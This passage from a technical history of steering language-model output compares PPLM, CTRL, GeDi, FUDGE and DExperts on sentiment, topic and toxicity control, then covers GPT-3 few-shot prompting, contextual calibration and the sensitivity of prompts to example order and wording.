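| RL-tuned GPT-2 | Positive sentiment | 45 | 13.3% | 84.4% |

PPLM's score depended partly on what it was compared with. For sentiment, it scored 73.7% in the first experiment, where annotators compared it with other versions of GPT-2, and 61.1% here, where they compared it with weighted decoding. These percentages are therefore better for comparing two methods within a row than for estimating how often either would satisfy a user.

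PPLM and CTRL performed about equally well. CTRL led on sentiment by 23 texts to 21, and PPLM led on topics by 56 to 50. This was a good result for PPLM, because CTRL has more than four times as many parameters and had learned its codes in training. But each PPLM text was the best from a batch of ten, while CTRL, which decodes almost greedily, produced one text per opening.

The comparison also measured how well a few of CTRL's codes controlled the text, which the CTRL paper had not done. All 20 texts generated with the code Christianity counted as religious, but only 5 of the 20 generated with Legal counted as about law. Both codes were trained in the same run, so a developer could not assume that one code would work as well as another.

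Weighted decoding was a weaker baseline. For topics, the researchers multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11 and sampled from the five most likely tokens. This does little for low-ranked words on the list and nothing for related words outside it. They thought this explained why changing the activations worked better. However, weighted decoding scored 63.3% on law, compared with PPLM's 40.6% in the earlier experiment, perhaps because legal writing uses so many of the listed words.

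For sentiment, weighted decoding did no better than unsteered GPT-2. The researchers multiplied each candidate's probability by the classifier's score for the text with that candidate added, with no setting to strengthen the effect. The classifier used an average over the whole text, which one more token hardly changes, so the candidates' scores would have been close together. A stronger version might have done better, so the failure of this simple form is only limited evidence against reweighting in general.

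### The comparison with an RL-tuned GPT-2

The widest gap was between PPLM and the GPT-2 that OpenAI had tuned for positive sentiment. Annotators judged 38 of PPLM's 45 texts positive, but only 6 of the fine-tuned model's. A more detailed table in the same paper gives the fine-tuned model 26.7%, or 12 texts, with no explanation for the difference. PPLM did clearly better on either figure, so a reader in 2019 could have concluded that a small classifier was better than training on human feedback.

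The PPLM test is a weak test of RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues had trained their model to add 24 tokens to passages of 32 to 64 tokens from novels, whereas the PPLM test gave it a few words, such as "The potato", and asked for a longer text. The model's published continuations often express positive feeling through characters who smile at each other, which may not work in texts about potatoes or lakes. Its texts in the PPLM test had an average perplexity of 217, compared with 47 for PPLM's in the main sentiment experiment, so they were probably strange in other ways too.

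The size of the fine-tuned model is also uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues got their main results with a 774-million-parameter model, but their public code worked only with the 124-million-parameter version, and the fine-tuned models they released were that size. Dathathri and colleagues used the public code but listed the fine-tuned model as having 345 million parameters, which matches neither. If they tested the public version, it was about a third the size of the GPT-2 that PPLM steered. PPLM also had the advantage of choosing from ten texts, while the fine-tuned model's texts were not selected.

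The annotators' ratings also differed from those of a separate classifier, trained on a different set of film reviews, which rated 77.8% of the fine-tuned model's texts as positive. The classifier could only label texts positive or negative, while the annotators could answer "neither", but the gap is so large that it is hard to tell how positive the fine-tuned model's texts were.

The fine-tuned model had easily beaten the original GPT-2 in OpenAI's own test, which was much closer to the conditions of its training. The two results are compatible because a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of human judgements can do well under conditions like those of its training and badly elsewhere. PPLM's classifier handled the change from film reviews to general openings better. This was a reasonable point in PPLM's favour, but it doesn't show how PPLM would compare with a model trained on human feedback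 about the same kinds of text.

### Reducing toxic text

To make GPT-2 less offensive, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on a public collection of toxic comments and moved GPT-2's activations in the direction that lowered the classifier's toxicity score. They updated the activations 10 times per token and did no reranking. Four volunteers labelled the resulting texts as toxic or non-toxic.

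The first test used adversarial openings, strings of mostly unrelated words that a computer search had found to provoke racist output from GPT-2. The researchers generated 50 texts from each of ten such openings, both with and without steering. Steering reduced the number of toxic texts from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 of 500 (4.6%). The toxicity rate fell for every opening, from a range of 48% to 82% without steering to a range of 2% to 12% with it.

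The second test used ordinary openings that named an ethnic or religious group, again with 50 texts each.

| Opening | Toxic without steering | Toxic with steering |
|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 (10%) | 3 (6%) |
| "Jews" | 6 (12%) | 2 (4%) |
| "Blacks" | 4 (8%) | 5 (10%) |

The number of toxic texts fell from 15 to 10 out of 150 in total. None of the three changes, including the one increase, was statistically significant. The researchers said the method "works well" on both kinds of opening, but the evidence supports this only for the adversarial ones. The second test was too small to show a moderate benefit because so few texts were toxic to begin with.

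The difference may be due to the adversarial strings being unusually fragile. The search had tuned them to the original GPT-2, so almost any disturbance of the activations might weaken them. The researchers didn't test a random push of the same size, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the classifier. They also gave no fluency ratings for these texts, so it is unclear how the reduction affected fluency. Later researchers tested PPLM on many more openings.

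Uber was pleased with the result but wrote that toxic output limits where language models "can be safely deployed", and that "much work remains" to prevent it and to keep models in line with their designers' intentions. It also pointed out that almost the same mechanism could make a model more toxic, since a user would only have to reverse the push.

### What a product would have needed

In the post announcing PPLM, Uber wrote that it invests in language models to give customers faster and better support, but it did not report using PPLM for this. Dathathri and colleagues suggested that their method could serve as a "simple baseline" for open-ended writing tasks. Neither Uber nor the researchers said whether PPLM was reliable enough for a product, so readers have to judge that from the results.

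The failure rates would have been hard to accept in most products. Even with reranking, about half the texts missed the topic and a quarter missed the sentiment. A writer looking for ideas can ignore bad suggestions, but a customer asking for help would see only one reply. The researchers also showed PPLM filling in the gaps of a story outline, where a strange turn may be welcome. About one text in 22 was still toxic on the adversarial openings, so a public service would have needed another safeguard.

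The better results also required a lot of computation. Sentiment control used ten updates per token and generated ten candidate texts, or about 100 updates for each token in the final text. The GeDi paper later measured how much PPLM's updates slowed generation.

Each attribute also needed its own settings. The step size was 0.01 for topics, 0.02 for toxicity and 0.03 for sentiment, and religion had a different fusion setting from the other topics. Steering an opening towards an unrelated topic required two or three times the usual step size. According to Uber, some of these texts began to repeat keywords, and passages that combined several attributes became less coherent. A product has to handle openings that its developers have never seen, and a setting strong enough for difficult openings may ruin the text generated from others.

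The settings did not transfer well between models either. In the instructions published with their code, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warned that the best values for a different copy of GPT-2 and a different classifier differed from those in the paper by roughly a factor of five. To reduce repetition, they suggested a smaller step size, a larger KL penalty, more weight on the original probabilities, or fewer steered tokens.

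A better attribute model might have helped. PPLM works with any classifier that provides a gradient, so in principle a developer could have used a reward model trained on human comparisons of whole answers. Dathathri and colleagues tried only word lists and one-layer classifiers, which were central to keeping the method's training requirements low. Their experiments therefore can't show how much of PPLM's limitations came from pushing activations and how much from using such simple signals to do it.

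PPLM also needs to read and change the model's cache and run a backward pass through the model. This was easy with GPT-2, because anyone could download it. Customers who send prompts to a company's server and receive text back can't do either, so only the company could offer them this kind of control. Prompting requires only sending text, which made it a much easier way for outside developers to steer GPT-3.

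## GeDi: a second language model reweights each next word

GeDi, which Salesforce researchers published in September 2020, uses a second, smaller language model to steer a larger one. The smaller model estimates how well each possible next token fits the desired attribute, and GeDi lowers the probability of the tokens that fit badly. GeDi needs only the larger model's next-token probabilities, so outside developers could use it on GPT-3. Three of GeDi's seven developers had also worked on CTRL.

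Salesforce AI Research's announcement, *GeDi* (2020), explained why the researchers did not rely on other methods. They expected prompts would not work for every attribute, and noted that results can depend on the exact wording. Fine-tuning a large model is expensive and can erase some of what it has learned, and fine-tuning on human feedback also needs "expensive annotations". *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the paper with tests on GPT-3, called PPLM and similar methods "too slow to be useful in practice for many applications".

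### Two passes instead of 50,000

To help choose the word after "The party was", an ordinary classifier would have to score "The party was amazing", "The party was awful" and so on for all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, with a separate pass for each.

A language model, by contrast, gives a probability for every possible next token in a single pass, and GeDi uses this to build a faster classifier. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 with control codes, much as in CTRL, on film reviews labelled positive or negative. While the larger model generates text, this guide model runs twice per token, once with the wanted code c and once with the opposite code c̄. Bayes' rule then turns each token's two probabilities into an estimate of whether the text would have the attribute:

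P(c | x_1:t) = P(x_1:t | c)^(1/t) / [P(x_1:t | c)^(1/t) + P(x_1:t | c̄)^(1/t)]

Here x_1:t is the text so far plus the candidate token, and t is its length in tokens. The guide has already computed the probabilities of the earlier tokens, so it only has to compute the last one. The exponent 1/t normalizes for length. Without it, small differences multiply over a long text until every candidate scores almost exactly 0 or 1, and the scores no longer help in choosing between them.

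The paper illustrates the idea with a toy example that ignores the earlier words and the length exponent. After "The party was", the guide gives "amazing" a probability of 0.09 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative code, so the chance that the text is positive is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. "Cinematic" has a probability of 0.2 under both codes, so it scores 0.5. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" far too high a probability, but it does so under both codes, so the bias cancels out.

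GeDi combines these scores with the larger model's probabilities:

P_w(x_t | x_<t, c) ∝ P_LM(x_t | x_<t) · P(c | x_1:t)^ω

The exponent ω sets the strength. The table applies it to four words with invented base probabilities.

| Next word | Base model | Guide's score | Steered, ω = 2 | Steered, ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| okay | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| awful | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
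| amazing | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| cinematic | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The probability of "awful" falls almost to zero at ω = 2, and "amazing" is clearly the most likely word at ω = 4. The guide gives "cinematic" and "okay" the same score, so "cinematic" stays a tenth as likely as "okay" at both settings, as it is in the base model.

The researchers used much larger values of ω, from 30 for sentiment to 150 for topics. One reason is the length exponent, which reduces the weighting's effect on each new word as the text grows. If the earlier words are equally likely under both codes, "amazing" scores 0.63 as the fourth token of a text but only 0.505 as the hundredth. At ω = 30, the weighting makes "amazing" about 1,200 times more likely relative to a neutral word in the first case, and only 1.4 times in the second.

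GeDi also filters the candidate words. It ranks them by the guide's score, keeps the best until their combined reweighted probability reaches a threshold, and deletes the rest. The threshold for sentiment was 30%. In the table's ω = 2 column, "amazing" alone has a probability of 46%, so the filter would remove every other word. The filter without the weighting produced the right sentiment in 95% of texts, according to a classifier, compared with 96% for the two together. The filter alone was less effective against toxicity. A classifier judged 24% of the texts toxic with the filter alone, 13% with the weighting alone and 8% with both.

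A developer could also use an ordinary classifier small enough to run on every candidate. The researchers tried one built on an LSTM, an older and simpler type of neural network. It was slightly slower than GeDi and controlled the text less well, producing the right sentiment in 73% of texts and toxicity in 18%.

### The wait for a page of text

Krause and colleagues timed the generation of 256-token texts with GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, on one graphics processor.

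| Method | Seconds per token | Wait for 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unsteered | 0.060 | 15 seconds |
| GeDi | 0.095 | 24 seconds |
| PPLM | 3.116 | 13 minutes 18 seconds |

GeDi's extra computation is two passes through the guide, and this amount stays the same however large the base model is. PPLM's ten updates per token all run through the base model, and they take more computation as the text gets longer.

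Researchers outside Salesforce also found GeDi much faster than PPLM. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) timed 20-token continuations from a smaller GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Unsteered generation took 0.09 seconds, GeDi 0.28 and PPLM 25.4. GeDi roughly tripled the generation time because its guide was almost half the size of the base model. Its overhead is small only when the base model is much larger than the guide.

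### Film-review training, book openings

CTRL had learned sentiment from product reviews, and GeDi's guide had learned it from film reviews. Krause and colleagues tested whether this sentiment control carried over to other writing by using about the first 150 characters of 50 book chapters as prompts. Three online workers rated each continuation from 1 to 5 for positivity and for how much it read like a book. They also used a separate classifier to check whether each continuation had the requested sentiment. The table gives the results with greedy decoding, listing the figure for positive steering first and the figure for negative steering second.

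| Method | Right sentiment (classifier) | Positivity (people) | Book-like (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 96% / 96% | 3.73 / 2.15 | 4.18 / 4.21 |
| PPLM | 76% / 78% | 3.70 / 2.57 | 4.31 / 4.31 |
| Guide model writing by itself | 62% / 76% | 3.13 / 2.30 | 3.18 / 2.70 |
| CTRL | 48% / 48% | 2.85 / 2.87 | 3.76 / 3.59 |

With random sampling, GeDi's success rose to between 98% and 100%, and PPLM's fell to between 62% and 66%.

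GeDi's lead over PPLM was smaller in human ratings than in the classifier's scores. With positive steering and greedy decoding, people rated the two almost the same (3.73 and 3.70), although their classifier scores were 20 points apart. GeDi's lead was clearer for negative text and with sampling. Negative steering also reduced quality somewhat. With greedy decoding, people rated the fluency of GeDi's negative texts at 4.06, compared with 4.35 for unsteered GPT2-XL.

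CTRL's codes had no visible effect on sentiment. Their 48% success rate was about what chance would give, and workers rated the texts written under the five-star code no more positive than those written under the one-star code. The workers also thought that 27% of CTRL's texts resembled Amazon reviews. The researchers tried combining a rating with the code Books, but the positive and negative versions were usually identical for several sentences. They called the tendency to fall back on the training source "a critical drawback of CTRL-style generation". Three of them had helped build CTRL, so this is good evidence that its own developers had come to see a serious weakness in control codes. They responded by using codes differently.

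When GeDi's guide wrote the text itself, it had the same weakness, and 61% of its continuations resembled film reviews. One prompt came from a scene in which a woman named Tracy thanks Jennifer and Bella for coming in. The guide turned this into a review praising Jennifer Aniston's acting. When the guide steered GPT2-XL instead, the story continued. Tracy snapped at her visitors under negative steering and talked warmly about a school for girls under positive steering.

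### Detoxifying GPT-2 and GPT-3

For toxicity, the researchers trained a guide on online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with the codes "dirty" and "clean". To find prompts that seemed harmless but often led to toxic text, they took openings from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark that an automatic detector rated as borderline. They generated 32 continuations of each with GPT2-XL and kept the 100 openings whose continuations a second classifier scored as most toxic. Three people then judged one text per prompt from each method, and the majority decided.

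| Method | Toxic texts | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, greedy | 60% | 4.32 |
| with GeDi | 27% | 4.47 |
| with PPLM | 28% | 4.41 |
| GPT2-XL, sampled | 49% | 4.10 |
| with GeDi | 16% | 4.07 |
| with PPLM | 30% | 4.19 |
| GPT-3, greedy | 57% | 4.32 |
| with GeDi | 21% | 4.23 |

GeDi removed more than half of the toxic texts in each case, with little effect on fluency. It did no better than PPLM with greedy decoding but clearly better with sampling. The choice of prompts may have helped GeDi. The second classifier had learned to recognise toxicity from the same set of comments as the guide, so the test concentrated on the kind of toxicity that a model could learn to recognise from those comments.

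The researchers also ran a larger test with 5,000 prompts from the same benchmark and scored the results only with the automatic detector. When the prompt was not toxic, GeDi cut GPT-3's share of toxic continuations from 5% to 1%. When the prompt was already toxic, the share fell only from 79% to 69% for GPT-3 and from 79% to 67% for GPT-2. This is probably because insults and threats are the most likely continuations of a toxic opening, and guided decoding can choose only among words to which the base model assigns a reasonably high probability. GeDi helped least with toxic messages, which a public service receives from some of its users.

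*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reported that an early version of the guide sometimes ended a text in the middle of a sentence. The guide could not give a text a high probability of being clean until the text had ended, so it probably favoured ending early, before anything toxic could appear. The researchers fixed this by manually setting the guide to start from a high probability that the text was clean, and then had to make the filter stricter to compensate.

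The 2020 version of the paper called GeDi "by far the most practical existing method" for detoxifying large language models, in large part because of its speed. The developers had in mind models like GPT-3, which companies were starting to build into products, but they did not report using GeDi in a product.

### Steering GPT-3 through OpenAI's API

GeDi could steer GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which returned the log-probabilities of up to 100 of the most likely next tokens. This was enough for GeDi, whereas PPLM needs the model's cache and gradients, which the API did not provide. Krause and colleagues sent the prompt to the API, reweighted the 100 candidates with their guide, chose one, added it to the prompt and repeated the process. The guide had 345 million parameters, about 1/500 as many as GPT-3's 175 billion.

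All tokens outside the top 100 got a probability of zero, so GeDi could not choose them. The researchers tripled ω from 30 to 90 to steer more aggressively among the tokens that remained. The procedure also needed a separate request for every token, so a 256-token text took 256 requests. Each request sent the server the original prompt and the text generated so far, which added up to 256 copies of the prompt and more than 32,000 generated tokens.

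GeDi was only partly independent of the base model. Its guide had to divide text into the same tokens as the base model, and the provider had to keep making the base model's next-token probabilities available. An outside developer could lose this kind of control if the provider changed the API.

### FUDGE and DExperts

Two university groups developed the idea further in 2021. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, returned to an ordinary classifier but trained it on unfinished text. Their formula is the plain Bayes form, applied one token at a time:

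P(x_t | x_<t, a) ∝ P(x_t | x_<t) · P(a | x_1:t)

Yang and Klein cut each training text off at every possible point and gave all the fragments the label of the finished text, so the classifier learned to predict how a text would turn out. This allows some planning. In a text about space, FUDGE produced "mysterious ship", which was not on its word list but led naturally to "Earth", which was. FUDGE limits the extra computation by using a small classifier and scoring only the 200 most likely tokens. Unlike GeDi, it has no strength exponent or filter, and Yang and Klein criticised GeDi for relying on "several heuristics". In a test on the seven topics from the PPLM paper, people judged 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's to be on topic, and rated FUDGE's slightly more fluent. PPLM ran without reranking, but earlier tests had shown that reranking added little for topics. Generating all 420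 texts took FUDGE 15 minutes and PPLM a few hours.

Liu and colleagues dropped the classifier and combined the probabilities of three language models directly:

P̃(x_t | x_<t) ∝ P(x_t | x_<t) · [P⁺(x_t | x_<t) / P⁻(x_t | x_<t)]^α

P⁺ comes from an "expert", a model fine-tuned on the wanted kind of text, and P⁻ from an "anti-expert", fine-tuned on the unwanted kind. GeDi's factor can never exceed 1, so it works mainly by making unsuitable words less likely, while the ratio in DExperts can also make a word much more likely. In the toy example, with both exponents at 2, GeDi's scores multiply the probability of "amazing" relative to "cinematic" by 3.2, and the ratio multiplies it by 81. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts was 52% for GPT-2, 22% with GeDi and 13% with DExperts, according to an automatic detector. Average perplexity was 25 for GPT-2,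 60 with GeDi and 32 with DExperts. This suggests that GeDi made the text less natural, although Salesforce's own raters had found almost no loss of fluency. On Ada, a smaller version of GPT-3, DExperts reduced the chance of a toxic text from 52% to 11%, working through the same list of 100 tokens.

### Attributes that someone has to label

By the middle of 2021, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts had removed PPLM's main practical problems. They were fast enough for ordinary use, needed no gradients or access to the base model's internals, and gave good control without generating ten texts and discarding nine. Developers who could obtain the next-token probabilities no longer had good reason to reject guided decoding because of its speed or the access it required.

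The developers still had to choose the steering strength for each task and model, and none of the methods could guarantee the result. The methods were weakest when the prompt favoured the opposite result. Liu and colleagues collected prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively all 25 times, then tried to steer the continuations towards positive text. A classifier judged 36% of the continuations positive with DExperts, 27% with GeDi, 19% with CTRL and 9% with PPLM. On neutral prompts, DExperts reached 94% and GeDi 86%.

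The largest remaining limitation was that someone had to name each attribute in advance and, in most cases, collect labelled examples of it. A small number of examples could be enough. Liu and colleagues matched GeDi's reduction in toxicity after about three minutes of training on some 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text. But the labels also determine what counts as the attribute. Toxicity detectors tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups, as Liu's and Krause's teams both acknowledged, so a guide with the same bias could steer a model away from harmless text about those groups.

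GeDi had some success steering text towards topics its guide had not seen in training. Krause and colleagues trained a guide on three topics to tell whether a topic word matched a news story, then gave it a fourth. A classifier recognised the new topic in 62% of texts when it was sports, compared with 6% for unsteered GPT-2. The figures were 36% and 4% for business, but only 30% and 22% for world news. According to the 2020 version of the paper, new topics worked less well with longer prompts, and the researchers had tried only topics that fit in a single token.

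Like CTRL's codes, these methods could not handle requests that nobody had anticipated, such as an explanation of a tax form that a ten-year-old could follow. FUDGE can combine several classifiers, but each one must be defined and trained separately. Human ratings of whole answers could have provided a more general signal for training a guide, but none of the three groups tried this. In 2020, Krause and colleagues suggested that GeDi might one day guide text towards better writing and more common sense, and they expected it to work for "any attribute that we can accurately classify".

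## GPT-3: steering by prompt in tests and in products

GeDi and similar methods required developers to name and label each attribute in advance. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, seemed to remove that requirement. A user could describe a task in ordinary English, add a few examples, and use the same unchanged model to translate text or answer quiz questions.

### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

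Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate a word into French. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example. A few-shot prompt adds as many as fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. The model's weights stay the same, so the examples affect only its response to the prompt that contains them.

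The examples make the right kind of answer a likely continuation. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with film reviews. The prompt contains the line "Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative", then a positive review in the same form, and ends with "Input: Amazing. Sentiment:". The model should then assign most of the probability to "Positive" and "Negative", and a program only has to check which is more likely.

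More examples in the prompt usually helped. The table shows GPT-3's scores on two question-answering tests. The first has questions about a passage, and the second has quiz questions that GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1 score) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA (accuracy) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-3's few-shot score on TriviaQA was as good as that of any model fine-tuned to answer under the same conditions. On some other tasks, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with examples.

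Brown and colleagues presented prompting as an alternative to fine-tuning, which needs thousands of labelled examples for each new task. A prompt can also ask for a topic, tone or format that no control code covers, and no second model has to run alongside the first. In 2020 it was easy to infer that prompting made control codes and guided decoding unnecessary, though Brown and colleagues did not claim this. Zhao and colleagues noted that developers can change the system immediately by changing the prompt, that people without technical training can write prompts, and that a single copy of the model can serve every task.

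GPT-3's developers doubted that next-token prediction would be enough. Brown and colleagues wrote that specifying a task with this kind of training means "forcing the desired task into a prediction problem", whereas a virtual assistant might be better understood as acting towards a goal. They expected that making such models larger would eventually stop helping, and the promising additions they listed included learning the objective from humans and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. OpenAI was therefore interested in adding human feedback to GPT-3 before it had any experience with customers' prompts.

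In a passage about misuse, the same paper says that methods for "controlling" the content of language models were "still at a very early stage". OpenAI had asked security analysts whether well-funded groups, such as state-backed propagandists, would want to use language models, and the analysts gave poor control as one reason to think they would not. The remark does not show what product developers thought of the steering methods of 2019.

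### The moon landing and the small dog

In the moon-landing example that OpenAI published in January 2022, a zero-shot prompt failed. GPT-3 was asked for an explanation and replied with more requests of the same kind. Fortune (2022) described much the same behaviour on the day of the announcement, with climate change among the substitute subjects.

*Instructions and Alignment* (O'Connor, 2025), a set of university lecture slides, includes a textbook passage that pairs this with a request to translate "The small dog" into French. The output was "The small dog crossed the road." Here too the continuation is ordinary text, since "The small dog" is a good start for an English sentence.

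A user who knows this can often work around it. To get an explanation of the moon landing, the user could end the prompt with "The teacher told her class of six-year-olds:", so that an explanation naturally comes next, or open it with two finished explanations of other subjects. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 "can be coaxed" into tasks with "carefully engineered text prompts". It also suggested that training on human feedback mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompt engineering alone.

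### The order of the examples

Zhao and colleagues measured how much the exact wording of a prompt mattered. They varied the examples, their order and the format, and recorded how often GPT-3 classified new texts correctly.

Their best-known result comes from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, about half of them positive. The researchers drew ten random sets of four examples and tried all 24 possible orders of each set. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. With just two examples in the prompt, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did. The researchers also wrote 14 other prompt formats, including some that imitated conversations and web pages. Some had higher average accuracy, but in all of them accuracy varied widely from one set of examples to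 another.

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases:

- GPT-3 tends to repeat the answer that is most common in the prompt.
- It also tends to repeat the answer nearest the end. After three positive examples and one negative one, in that order, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative.
- It favours words that are common in its training text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

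These biases come from next-token training. Repeating a recent word or choosing a common one often works for predicting how a web page continues, but it is unreliable for judging whether a review is positive.

The results for film reviews come from a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, about 1/65 the size of the full model, though people often quote the 54% to 93% range as if it described the model OpenAI's customers knew as GPT-3. The full model was much steadier on this task, with a mean accuracy of 93.6% and a standard deviation of 3.3 points across five sets of four examples. It was much less steady on other tasks. Its accuracy at sorting news stories by subject, for example, had a standard deviation of 10.9 points. Extra examples did not always help. When the task was to identify the kind of answer a question called for, the full model's mean accuracy fell from 60.2% with four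 examples to 45.6% with eight.

### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a cheap remedy called contextual calibration. They first gave GPT-3 the prompt with a meaningless input, such as "N/A", where the review would normally go. A fair classifier would give "Positive" and "Negative" equal probability. Any difference is a measure of the bias that this particular prompt produces, and the researchers divided it out:

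q_i = p_i / p_i^cf

Here p_i is the probability that GPT-3 assigns to answer i given the real input, and p_i^cf is the probability it assigns to the same answer given the content-free input. The program chooses the answer with the largest q_i.

Suppose GPT-3 gives "N/A" 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and gives a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Without correction, the review counts as positive. The correction divides the review's scores by those for "N/A", which gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 for positive and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 for negative. The answer becomes negative because GPT-3 scored the review as less positive than "N/A". With two possible answers, this correction is the same as raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

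In practice the researchers averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs, one of them empty. The table shows mean accuracy with four examples and, in brackets, the standard deviation across five sets of examples.

| Task | Model size | Uncorrected | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 2.7 billion | 59.1% (10.2) | 79.9% (7.8) |
| Film-review sentiment | 175 billion | 93.6% (3.3) | 94.3% (1.0) |
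| Subject of a news story | 2.7 billion | 43.3% (8.3) | 71.1% (8.5) |
| Subject of a news story | 175 billion | 61.0% (10.9) | 85.9% (1.3) |
| Type of question | 2.7 billion | 25.8% (11.5) | 38.6% (13.2) |
| Type of question | 175 billion | 60.2% (7.6) | 69.7% (1.4) |

For the full model, calibration removed most of the variation on these three tasks. It helped much less when GPT-3 had to decide whether one sentence implied another, where accuracy rose from 58.7% to 60.4% and still varied by 8.1 points. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) reports similarly mixed results for another large model, Bloom. With four examples in the prompt, calibration raised Bloom's average accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9% but lowered its accuracy on some tasks.

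Zhao and colleagues said that calibration reduces the need for prompt engineering but does not eliminate it. It also suits only a narrow kind of task, in which a developer can list the possible answers and read their probabilities. The researchers left open-ended writing to future work. A chatbot's reply has no obvious equivalent of "equal probability for positive and negative".

Calibration corrects for unstable prompts by altering GPT-3's output probabilities, so a developer who adopted it was no longer steering by prompt alone. GeDi does something similar when it compares two control codes to cancel out the guide model's bias, but calibration takes its correction from GPT-3 itself and needs no second model.

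### Good orders do not carry over

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of order on four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3, again using all 24 orders of four film-review examples. They found no orders that were consistently better across models, so developers could not learn a good order once and reuse it. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders on the two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05, which is practically none.

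This matters for products because a provider may replace the model behind its service. A prompt that a developer tuned for one version may be only average, or even bad, for the next.

Calibration raised accuracy in these experiments too, but accuracy still varied a good deal with the order. Lu and colleagues noticed that bad orders usually led the model to give nearly everything the same label, and built their own remedy on that:

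1. Use every order of the examples as a prompt and let the model write new examples.
2. Pool the new texts and throw away their labels, which may be wrong.
3. Classify the pooled texts with each order in turn.
4. Keep the orders whose predicted labels are the most evenly spread.

The measure of spread is the entropy, −Σ p_v log p_v, where p_v is the share of texts that get label v. For two labels, it is 0.69 when they are equally common and 0.20 when 95% of the texts get the same label. Using this measure needs no extra labelled data, but it assumes that the labels should be roughly equally common, so it would work badly for a spam filter if only one message in a hundred were spam.

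On film reviews, the largest GPT-2 averaged 66.8% accuracy over all orders and 81.8% over the orders the method selected. Using the correct answers to choose the orders gave 86.1%. Across all models and eleven tasks, the average relative improvement was 13%.

The full GPT-3 had less to gain from a well-chosen order of examples. Its accuracy on film reviews was 93.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so the order made little difference. On separating subjective sentences from objective ones, its accuracy was 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. These figures come from two sets of examples with 12 orders each, because running the full model was expensive. Together with Zhao and colleagues' results, they suggest that size reduced the problem on easy tasks but that much of it remained on harder ones.

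### Misleading instructions

The order of the examples ought not to matter, and the instruction ought to. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested the instruction on a task called textual entailment, in which a model reads two sentences and says whether the second follows from the first. They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds:

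| Kind of template | Text placed with the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling fish flakes for stock |
| Null | Nothing |

A person who took the misleading questions literally would answer "no" most of the time and score badly. GPT-3, with 16 solved examples in the prompt, did about as well with misleading and irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. Only the null templates did clearly worse, with accuracy below 50%, so the text between the sentences had some effect, though apparently not through its meaning.

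Webson and Pavlick concluded that a good score does not prove that a model understood an instruction as a person would. For GPT-3, the result may have a simpler explanation. Sixteen solved examples already show the task, and a person might also follow them and ignore an odd question about sports news. Zero-shot tests did not settle this, because without examples GPT-3 scored only slightly above chance, whatever the template. The experiment also covers only one type of task, with one-word answers, so it does not show that GPT-3 would ignore an instruction to write a poem or use short sentences.

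Fine-tuning on instructions had only partly solved the problem by then. Webson and other researchers had fine-tuned T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model, on many tasks written as instructions. In a zero-shot test, it was the only model to respond differently to all the kinds of template. It still scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a template that asked whether the text was grammatical.

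Webson and Pavlick thought this could be a practical danger as companies began to sell such models. Because prompts look like instructions to a person, users may believe that the model has understood and followed them. A GPT-3 prompt that asked for polite and truthful answers might get them mostly because of its examples, and the developer would find this out only by testing the request and the examples separately.

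### What OpenAI told developers to put in the prompt

People still built products with GPT-3. OpenAI opened the model to outside developers through an API in mid-2020 and, by its own count, had tens of thousands of developers by the time it dropped the waiting list in November 2021. It gave newcomers a library of dozens of sample prompts and a web page called the Playground for trying them.

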